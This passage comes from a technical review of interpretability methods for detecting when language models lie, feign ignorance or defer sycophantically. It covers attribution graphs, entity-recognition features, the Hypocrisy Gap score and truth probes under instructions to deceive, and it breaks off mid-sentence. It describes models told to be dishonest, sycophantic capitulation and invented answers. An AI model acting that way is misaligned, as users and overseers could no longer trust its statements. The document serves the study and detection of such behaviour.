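They call this a skip transcoder. On Gemma 2 2B, replacing an MLP layer with a skip transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an autoencoder trained on the layer's output. The skip transcoder's features were also easier to label, scoring 84.6% in the fuzzing test against 80.5% for the autoencoder's. On Pythia-160M, they also tested plain transcoders, whose features were much easier to label than the autoencoder's but which made the model's predictions slightly less accurate.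 Dunefsky and colleagues had found a more favourable result for accuracy.

The linear path is a drawback for tracing because whatever passes through W_skip has no features or labels. Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues describe later tests on GPT-2 in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations. Skip transcoders reproduced layers more accurately but didn't increase the share of the computation that researchers could trace back to the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues think the linear paths may carry forward errors from earlier layers.

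Transcoders for single layers also tend to produce long, repetitive circuits, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave an 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting each feature read from one layer and write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. The estimate of layer l's MLP output is therefore a sum over the features of every layer up to l:

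ŷ_l = W₁→l a₁ + W₂→l a₂ + … + W_l→l a_l

where a₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and so on. All the Copenhagen steps then collapse into features in the first layer.

The shorter path is easier to read, but it may not be the one the model follows. In the same example, the single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, but the cross-layer transcoder did not. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true computation is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a computation with several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. If a cross-layer transcoder doesn't show a particular intermediate step, the model may still have taken it.

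### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features. They call the result a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Since errors build up across layers, they use a corrected version to study individual prompts. An attribution graph takes five steps:

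1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales activations, and keep both fixed from then on.
2. Replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's estimate plus the reconstruction error, so that the total exactly equals the original output.
3. Create a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each reconstruction error and each likely next token.
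4. Calculate the connections. As in the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature's contribution to a later node is its strength times a weight. The weight here adds up every direct route between the two, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads.
5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

With everything else frozen, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. In the Canberra example, the two features contributed 1.5 and 0.4. If an error node added 0.6, the total would be 2.5, and about a quarter of it would be unexplained. An error node stands for whatever the transcoder failed to capture, so it has no incoming connections and its contribution can't be traced back any further.

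For the pruning step, Ameisen and colleagues divide the size of each connection by the total going into its target. The three shares here would be 0.60, 0.16 and 0.24. If A is the table of all such shares, A² gives the influence along routes of two steps, A³ along routes of three, and the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If the feature for questions about the capital supplies 60% of the input to the "Canberra" feature, and the "Canberra" feature supplies half of the input to the word "Canberra", then the first feature has an influence of 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 on the word by this route. If researchers keep only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, a tenth of the nodes typically remain. That can still be hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand.

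The corrected model is built to give the original output on its prompt, however poor the transcoder is, so this agreement is not evidence that the graph is right. That evidence has to come from interventions on the original model. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one route from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from the name to basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either route strongly affected the model's score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the features of the other route, as expected from the graph.

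Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the earlier feature off. This is decent evidence that the graphs are useful for generating hypotheses, but they predicted effects many layers away much less accurately. The researchers also often had to set a feature to the negative of its value, rather than to zero, before the output changed noticeably, which suggests that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

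Researchers mostly study one prompt at a time because weights that apply to all prompts are hard to interpret. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text, so those connections probably have no effect in practice. The weight in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula is the same for every prompt, but a large weight doesn't mean the model ever uses the connection.

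### Computations a graph can miss

Freezing the attention patterns can leave the step a checker wants to see out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered B. The graph for that answer showed a feature for text that follows option B and features that promote saying "B", but not how the model determined that 1945 was right. The model probably chose it by attending to the correct option. Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy tests also used multiple-choice questions, so a graph of one of those answers might show which option the model picked without showing whether the facts or the user's remark led to that choice.

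Error nodes can also dominate a graph. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. Checks for deception could have the same problem, because their prompts may also be unusual.

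The type of transcoder affects how much of a graph is left unexplained. For a sentence ending "available via telephone", Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with single-layer transcoders. The rest came from error nodes.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's absence can explain an answer. In Haiku, for example, recognising a familiar name suppresses the features for being unable to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, so they had to suspect the mechanism before they could look for it.

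### Open transcoders and tracing tools

Outside researchers can build these graphs for several open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that finds, displays and tests circuits. It first supported Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and later Qwen3 4B. It also runs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, where users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint post. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes them to circuit-tracer to compute the graphs.

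Most open transcoders cover single layers, partly because cross-layer ones take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9B model about 3,800 hours. Gemma Scope 2 has single-layer transcoders for every Gemma 3 model up to 27B, but Hugging Face's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page lists cross-layer ones only for the 270M and 1B models. Single-layer transcoders can still be used for tracing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them, with 163,840 features each, to find circuits in Qwen3 models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them to find circuits in a chat version of Gemma 3 4B that also processes images.

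Newer tools address some of the gaps. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a graph generator from the OpenMOSS team that traces attention as well as MLP layers, which might help with cases like the multiple-choice question. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features in a graph, which researchers otherwise do by hand. The method produced useful annotations on 15 reference graphs, but it doesn't account for where in the prompt a feature is active. This could matter for a check on honesty, because the same "Canberra" feature might be active on both the user's words and the model's answer.

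## Testing whether a model recognises what it knows

A "Canberra" feature helps a checker who already suspects that the answer is Canberra, and only if the dictionary contains such a feature. To check the reply "I don't know", it may be enough to find out whether the model has any answer at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models that tend to be active on names the model can recall facts about, and others that tend to be active on names it can't.

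### Choosing the features

The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They gave the base version of each model unfinished sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared its completions with the database. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are rough. A model can guess a city's country without knowing the city, or know a city but not the facts they asked about.

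They then used the Gemma Scope autoencoders to record which features were active on the last token of each name, and gave each feature a separation score:

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

For features that respond to unknown entities, the two shares swap places.

A feature could get a high score on films just by responding to famous films. To find more general features, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score separately for each of the four types of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. Suppose one feature scores 0.8 on films, 0.7 on songs, 0.6 on cities and 0.1 on players, while another scores 0.45 on all four. The first has a higher average, but they would choose the second because its lowest score is 0.45 rather than 0.1. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary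 text, because these weren't specific to names.

In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off at around layer 9 of 26. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, analyses the same model with transcoders and reports shared entity features in layers 4 to 10, with the most at layer 10. So results from the two tools roughly agree on where recognition happens.

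The chosen features can distinguish nearly identical names. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and the other on "Michael Joordan". They also distinguish the film *12 Angry Men* from the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

### Songs released after the cutoff

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, so the models should not have recognised them.

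| Share of new songs that activate | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-entity feature | 13% | 22% | 6% |
| the unknown-entity feature | 76% | 55% | 53% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity feature was inactive on almost half the songs. Some new songs may share a title with something in the training data, which would explain part of this. Still, an inactive unknown-entity feature is only weak evidence that the model knows the entity.

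The features might also respond to predictable tokens rather than to known entities. The last word of a famous title is easy to predict from the words before it, so either kind of feature would be active there. To test this, the researchers ran the models on web text and compared each feature's strength with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations were never higher than 0.07, so predictability alone probably doesn't explain the features.

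### Raising the features

The causal test used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities while steering its activations:

x_new = x + αd

Here d is the feature's decoder direction and α scales it. They added the scaled direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. As a control, they did the same with ten random features.

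Raising the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question, even those about famous people. Asked where the basketball player LeBron James was born, the unmodified model answered Akron, Ohio, but the steered model said it could not provide personal details such as birthplaces. Removing the feature's direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream made the model decline far fewer questions.

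Raising the known-entity feature could make the model invent answers. Asked when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, the unmodified model declined to answer, but the steered model called him a professional baseball player and gave his date of birth as August 1, 1994. Across all the questions, though, this steering reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't reduce them at all. The effects of the unknown-entity feature were also weaker in Llama and in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B model.

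The autoencoders were trained on the base models, but models learn to decline questions largely through chat training. The researchers therefore think that chat training made use of a recognition mechanism the base model already had.

They also found one way the features could affect answers. Some attention heads in Gemma 2 2B copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads promotes words such as "NBA" and "Clippers". The heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and raising the known-entity feature increased it. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the top unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

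This complicates the LeBron James example, because the steering may have made it harder for the model to retrieve his birthplace. If so, the model was partly unable to answer, and its apparently false denial of knowledge was not clearly a lie under a definition that requires the model to know the truth in that context.

Asking the model directly what it knows works poorly. Ferrando and colleagues asked a model whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the known-entity feature moved its answers a little further toward "yes".

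### Whether the model uses the feature

Steering can change a model's behaviour in ways that the feature never does by itself. In Ferrando and colleagues' test, the steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they were added to. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed that both carry information about recognition, with the known-entity feature separating known from unknown entities at an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature at 0.75. They also reproduced the steering effect on 400 new questions, where steering raised the share the model declined from 33% to 79%. The steered figure would have been 92% with the original method of counting refusals, which searches for stock phrases.

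Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to specific strengths, only on the last token of the name. Without intervention, its strength on these questions never went above 31.7. When they set it to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, the model declined to answer only 1.5 percentage points more of the questions than before, which could easily be chance. When they set it to 117.8, the level that the published steering reaches, the model declined 12 points more.

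In another test, they paired questions about unknown entities with matched questions about known ones, and copied a feature's strength from the first kind to the second. They measured the effect as a share of the natural difference:

ρ = (refusal rate after copying − refusal rate before) / (refusal rate for unknown − refusal rate for known)

If the feature carried everything that makes the model decline, ρ would be 1. Copying the unknown-entity feature produced 12% of the natural 27.7-point difference, or about 3 points, and copying the known-entity feature produced 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

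Perhaps the information is there but a single feature doesn't capture it. Che and Li asked the same questions using common and rare names for the same entity, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt recovered almost all of this gain (10.6 points), but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The copying test can detect strong effects, since a set of 147 grammar features in another model scored about 0.95 on it.

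Other studies also find that a good detector of recognition may give little control over refusals. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested a different autoencoder feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It was active on 88% of the invented entities in their questions, such as the country "Norlandia", and on none of the real ones. Multiplying its strength by up to 50 changed no refusals. But *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction that gives strong control. Pushing activations along it toward "familiar" cut refusals about unknown and invented entities from 73% to zero. Pushes of the same size in random directions never caused a refusal and mostly reduced the model's output to nonsense. As the paper notes, they are a coarse experimental control because they show only that arbitrary pushes don't have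 the effect. Ferrando and colleagues' ten random features have a similar limitation.

A checker can use a feature to detect recognition even if the feature has little effect on the answer. The stronger claim that the model declined because it didn't recognise the name requires a steering test. That test should use strengths that the feature reaches naturally, and the published features mostly fail under those conditions.

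### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attribution graphs show in more detail how recognition could affect an answer. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku didn't recognise the name, and apologised that it could find no record of him. In the graph, features for being unable to answer received input from features that are active on any chat prompt, so refusal seems to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names further promoted refusal.

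When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed this default, and Haiku answered "Basketball". To test this explanation, the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Michael Batkin. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they switched those features off for Michael Jordan, Haiku sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty.

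Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work needed strengths well above the features' natural ones, so Che and Li's objection applies here too. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

One experiment suggests why a model might invent an answer when it could have declined. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which weakened its default refusal, and then guessed a plausible paper. Asked about a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't name a paper with confidence. "I don't know" would have been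 the honest answer about Karpathy too, even though the known-answer features were active.

### Uncertain answers and wrong answers

Since a model can recognise a name and still get the answer wrong, Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict mistakes. They used the chat version of the older Gemma 2B and read its features after the question but before the answer. They left out questions the model declined to answer, then picked the feature whose strength differed most reliably between right and wrong answers across films, cities and songs. It predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73. Its F1 score, which combines the share of mistakes it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, was 72 out of 100.

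In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and to reports that someone's condition was not disclosed. It therefore seems to represent missing information in general, including facts that nobody in the text knows. The model may reuse it for gaps in its own knowledge.

Being uncertain isn't the same as being wrong. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate the two in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options:

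H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄)

This is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option, and highest when all four are equally likely. The researchers kept the most confident quarter of the answers and the least confident quarter. They then made two comparisons:

- Uncertain right answers against confident right answers. Features that were stronger on the uncertain answers are uncertainty features.
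- Confident wrong answers against confident right answers. Features that were stronger on the wrong answers are incorrectness features.

In Llama, they found 700 features associated only with uncertainty, 255 associated only with incorrectness, and 102 associated with both, which they called "confounded". Then they switched off features from each group. Switching off a single uncertainty feature could lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Of the 137 incorrectness features they tested, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy.

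Some of these seemingly inactive features may be statistical flukes. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, and only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label when the researchers split the answers at the median entropy instead. Classifiers trained on the incorrectness features did barely better than chance at predicting whether an answer was right. This is a problem for checking a model's answers, because the model's uncertainty gives no warning of confident mistakes.

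*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. A search through 32,768 features of a small model found one that promotes the opening word of its refusals, but no comparable feature for invented answers. The features most associated with wrong answers had to do with the topic or phrasing. So there may be no single feature that marks an answer as made up, at least in the dictionaries researchers have searched.

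The confounded features were more useful. Patel and colleagues trained a classifier on just three of them, all from layer 18 of Llama's 32, and it predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.79. They then let the model answer only when the classifier estimated at least a 60% chance that the answer would be right. The model answered 53% of the questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 62% on the full set.

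But the entropy of the model's output predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.81, and can be calculated without an autoencoder. The three features are therefore useful mainly because they suggest where in the model the information is located and are available halfway through the computation.

The same experiment shows that Llama is poor at judging when to decline. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, it declined only 9% of the questions and answered 64% of the rest correctly. If the extra option didn't change its other answers, these figures imply that it would have got about 44% of the declined questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The model may therefore often have some relevant knowledge when it answers "I don't know", even if nothing in the prompt encourages it to withhold that knowledge.

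### Recognition and the stored fact

A recognition feature indicates whether the model is familiar with a name, but a model that denies knowing something is usually denying that it knows a particular fact. By Ferrando and colleagues' definition, a model can count as knowing a city because it gets the country and population right, so it may be telling the truth when it says it doesn't know the city's elevation. A model can also recognise a name and be wrong about it. The forum post on Gemma 2 2B reports that the model, when prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering its entity features still worked on this wrong answer.

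A checker's conclusion therefore depends on what the model denied. Suppose a model says it has never heard of LeBron James while its known-entity feature is strongly active. The statement is about recognition, so the feature is direct evidence against it. This evidence is far from conclusive, since an AUROC of 0.87 means the feature ranks an unknown entity above a known one in roughly one pair out of eight. If the model says only that it doesn't know where James was born, the active feature is a reason to investigate further, for example by asking for his birthplace several times in a neutral context. It doesn't show that the birthplace is stored anywhere in the model.

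A judge with only the transcript could guess as much for someone that famous, as in EleutherAI's trivia test, so a recognition feature would be more informative for an obscure name. The feature could be especially misleading after unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge), because the model might still recognise the name after losing the facts.

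## Comparing an internal truth signal with the model's answer

A model can recognise Australia without knowing its capital, so a more direct check is to find an internal signal about the particular claim and compare it with what the model wrote. If a model agrees with a user that the capital is Sydney, the check tests whether the model's activations still mark Canberra as the right answer. Shiromani and colleagues built a score for this comparison, the Hypocrisy Gap, from sparse autoencoder features.

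### Computing the gap

The score requires a truth direction, which comes from neutral yes-or-no prompts that ask the model whether a claim is correct. Shiromani and colleagues used each question twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would reply, encoded it with the autoencoder, and standardised each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They trained a logistic regression probe on these feature strengths, z. An L1 penalty on the probe's weights w sets most of them to zero, so only a few features define the direction. Dividing w by its length gives the truth direction v.

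In the pressured prompt, the model has to explain whether the user's wrong answer is correct and end with a fixed phrase that gives its verdict. This allows two scores:

T = v · z, from the neutral prompt with the true claim

F = v · z, averaged over everything the model writes under pressure

The researchers standardise T and F across all the test examples. The Hypocrisy Gap is then

H = T − F

Suppose, as an invented case, that v has only two nonzero weights: 0.8 on a feature for accurate statements and −0.6 on a feature for misconceptions. On the neutral claim that the capital is Canberra, the features have strengths of 1.5 and −0.5, so the raw T is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. If raw T averages 0.9 over the test set with a standard deviation of 0.5, T is 1.2. The user then suggests Sydney and the model argues for it. Over this reply the features average −0.2 and 0.4, so the raw F is −0.16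 − 0.24 = −0.4. If raw F averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, F is −2.0, and

H = 1.2 − (−2.0) = 3.2

Had the model defended Canberra with a raw F of 0.2, F would be 1.0 and H only 0.2.

Standardisation makes H average zero over the test set, so a model that gave in to every user would have the same average as one that never did. H can therefore rank a model's replies, but it can't measure how often they contradict the model's internal truth signal.

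### How well the gap predicts agreement

Shiromani and colleagues tested three small chat models on questions from a public sycophancy benchmark. Discarding replies without a clear verdict left 51 to 400 examples, depending on the model and layer. They measured how well H separated replies that agreed with the user from replies that didn't. Their baseline was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts, measured before the model wrote its explanation. The table gives the AUROC of each score, with a 5–95% interval for H.

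| Model | H | Baseline | T alone | F alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.731 (0.685–0.776) | 0.421 | 0.575 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.549 (0.486–0.614) | 0.453 | 0.534 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 (0.520–0.647) | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.361 |

H is a moderately good predictor on Gemma and a weak one on Llama. On Qwen, the interval includes 0.5, so H may be no better than guessing.

The baseline is also better than it looks. Its AUROC is below 0.5 on all three models, so flipping its sign improves it, to 0.579 on Gemma, 0.547 on Qwen and 0.501 on Llama. That is still well below H on Gemma, but level with it on Qwen. (A fair test would choose the sign on separate data.)

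The results for F are a bigger problem for the method. Shiromani and colleagues call F a poor and sometimes misleading indicator because its AUROC is at or below chance. But H subtracts F, so it already uses F in reverse. F alone, with its sign flipped, has an AUROC of 0.763 on Gemma and 0.639 on Llama. Both are higher than H's, though the intervals overlap. T is almost unrelated to whether the model agrees with the user, so including it seems to add mostly noise. The method was designed to compare neutral and pressured prompts, but that comparison doesn't improve detection on these two models.

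F could still be informative on its own. It is lower when the model sides with the user, as expected if the model represents its own explanation as false, but there are at least two more mundane explanations.

One problem is that F averages over the whole reply, including the verdict that H is supposed to predict. Suppose the reply about Sydney has 50 tokens, of which the last 10 are the verdict. If the explanation has an average score of 0 and the verdict an average of −2, the raw F is −0.4 and H is 3.2, as before, even though the explanation contributed nothing. Scoring only the tokens before the verdict would fix this.

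The other is that an argument for Sydney uses different words from an argument for Canberra, and F may just track the words. The baseline doesn't test this because it uses only the prompt. A person or another language model reading the explanation could probably guess most of the verdicts, so F should be compared with such a reader.

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, made such a comparison on a related task, identifying the sentences in a model's reasoning that commit it to a user's wrong answer. To find these sentences, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from each point and checked how often it reached the right answer. On a Llama-based model, a probe on the activations classified sentences with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a classifier that only counted words. On Falcon-H1R, the word-count classifier did better (75.9% against 67.2%), and on a 7B Qwen-based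 model the two were about equal. How much an internal signal adds to the text can therefore depend on the model.

Averaging over the reply may also hide changes within it. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each model's reasoning into 100 segments and tracked 50 autoencoder features labeled as related to sycophancy. When a model had accepted a suggestion in its direct answer but resisted it when reasoning step by step, the features were strong early on and dropped sharply within the first half of the reasoning. When the reasoning ended in agreement, they stayed active for much longer. The researchers chose the features by their labels, so the features may respond to agreeable wording rather than to a conflict with what the model knows.

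### Whether the model knew better

The AUROCs above are for predicting whether the model agreed with the user, which anyone can see from the last line of the reply. A checker needs to know whether the model agreed despite having the right answer, and often the model may not have had it. When Feng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for direct answers, it adopted the user's wrong suggestion on 51% of the questions it had previously answered correctly and 73% of those it had answered incorrectly. All six models they tested showed the same pattern for suggestions from users.

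Shiromani and colleagues address this by repeating the analysis on questions where the probe classifies the true claim as true. On this subset, H scored 0.739 on Gemma, 0.550 on Qwen and 0.558 on Llama, so restricting the questions made little difference. But the filter is weak. It doesn't require the probe to classify the false claim as false, so every question would pass if the probe classified every claim as true. It also uses the probe under test to decide what the model knows. Duszenko used the model's behaviour instead, asking each question ten times in a neutral setting and keeping only those the model answered correctly more than half the time.

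### Changing the autoencoder

The truth direction can only use what the autoencoder captures, so Shiromani and colleagues also tried training autoencoders on activations from the sycophancy task itself. This didn't help. On the same benchmark questions, the AUROC was between 0.526 and 0.530 for three models, and the log-probability baseline scored higher on two of them. On a second task, in which a user attributes a poem to the wrong author, the AUROC was between 0.564 and 0.585. They used activations from only 400 examples, so longer training might do better.

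Fine-tuning existing autoencoders gave much more striking results: 0.964 on Gemma 7B and 0.943 on Mistral 7B, against baselines of 0.693 and 0.730. There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers reflect a better reading of the model. The researchers fine-tuned on part of the same sycophancy data, and the paper doesn't state that they kept the test examples separate. The training loss is

L = z_expl · z_truth + λ‖z_expl + z_truth‖₁

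where z_truth and z_expl are the feature strengths for the neutral claim and for the explanation. The paper describes this as aligning the two, but minimising the product of two lists of nonnegative strengths pushes them apart. The loss therefore rewards the autoencoder for creating a gap between neutral prompts and explanations, whether or not the model has one. It also has no term for reconstruction error, so nothing in it keeps the features faithful to the activations.

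### Truth directions under social pressure

The gap may also be weak because a truth direction learned from neutral claims doesn't work on sycophantic answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by training ordinary probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of neutral claim: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies.

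Their sycophancy data avoids some of the problems above. They asked the model a science or mathematics question on its own, then asked it again with a biography of a user who claims expertise and prefers a certain answer. They counted the second response as a lie if the model dropped its own answer for the user's. They paired each lie with a case where the model kept its answer. The two cases had the same biography and question and differed only in which answer the user preferred.

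A probe trained on all kinds of data together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. So one direction can work for both plain claims and sycophantic lies, but training on plain claims doesn't find it. Chat training seems to make it harder to find. A probe trained on plain claims scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Shiromani and colleagues trained their direction on neutral claims in chat models, the combination that worked worst here.

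### Features that change under an instruction to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, compared whole sets of features instead of a single score. They gave chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked for a one-word answer, "True" or "False". They used three instructions:

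- Truthful: the model is an honest assistant, must always be truthful, and should assess the statement correctly.
- Neutral: the model is an assistant and should assess the statement.
- Deceptive: the model is a dishonest assistant, must always be deceptive, and should assess the statement incorrectly.

Both models mostly followed the instructions on simple statements. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma's fell from 98% to 16%. They followed the instructions less reliably on more varied claims. On one dataset of such claims, Llama still answered correctly 36% of the time under the deceptive instruction, and Gemma did so 44% of the time.

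For each layer, Long and colleagues averaged each feature's strength over a dataset under each instruction and compared the averages in three ways. For example, three features might average (2, 1, 0) under the truthful instruction and (0, 1, 2) under the deceptive one.

- The distance between the two lists is √(2² + 0² + 2²), or about 2.83.
- Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, is 1/5 = 0.2.
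- Their overlap is the number of features active under both instructions divided by the number active under at least one, which is 1/3.

In Llama, the difference between the truthful and deceptive averages grew fastest around layers 10 to 15 and peaked at layer 16. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 21. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and an overlap above 0.80.

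Long and colleagues also picked out the two features in each layer that changed the most. For example, one at layer 16 of Llama was active almost only under the truthful instruction, and one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive one. They suggest that features in the middle layers suppress a truth signal and later ones promote the deceptive answer.

However, the instructions differ in more than whether the model lies. Only the deceptive one contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and attention can carry information from those words to the token where the researchers read the features. The truthful instruction is a partial control, since it adds about as many words to the neutral instruction as the deceptive one does and barely changes the features. But it only asks the model to do what it would have done anyway, so it doesn't control for the topic of dishonesty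 or the extra work of reversing an answer. An instruction to give reversed answers as part of a code, with no mention of deception, would help separate these two effects.

The averages also mix true and false statements, so a difference between them reflects the instruction, not the truth of any one statement. A checker could use the switch-like features to detect that someone has told the model to lie, but the prompt already shows that. It would be useful for catching lies that nobody asked for, but Long and colleagues didn't test whether the features respond to those.

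They didn't test causes either, but Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) did in *Can LLMs Lie?*, using the same Llama model. They told the model to lie when answering questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and then disabled parts of the network. The important steps took place on the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. Those tokens received information from the subject of the question at around layer 10 and from words such as "lie" at around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the answer received the result at around layer 13. Disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the model's ordinary rate of mistakes.

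This makes it more credible that layers 10 to 15 help produce instructed lies. But one of the steps is reading the instruction to lie, so a model that lies without being told to may work differently.

### When truth and the required answer are exact opposites

Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict the answer each instruction called for. The probes were accurate under all three instructions, and most accurate near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie, and that later layers only change which word the model outputs.

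The probes can't show this. When the model is told to lie, the required answer is "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one. A probe could predict all the required answers by detecting whether the statement is true and reversing it, or by detecting which answer the model is about to give. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each instruction, so each probe could use a different signal.

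A more informative test is to train a probe on honest answers and apply it unchanged to lies. If the probe reads the upcoming answer rather than the truth, it should fail on the lies. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) reports this test on a Llama model. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred, with accuracies up to about 90%, but in later layers the probes for honest and lying prompts diverged. The researchers think the model may first estimate whether the statement is true and then reverse the result around layers 19 to 23. If so, a check would have to read the signal before the reversal.

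*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls the underlying problem "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. It answers with a letter, and the letter that stands for each value changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by tracking the letter.

With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on ally trials is therefore equally a probe for truth and a probe for the required answer. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so on those trials

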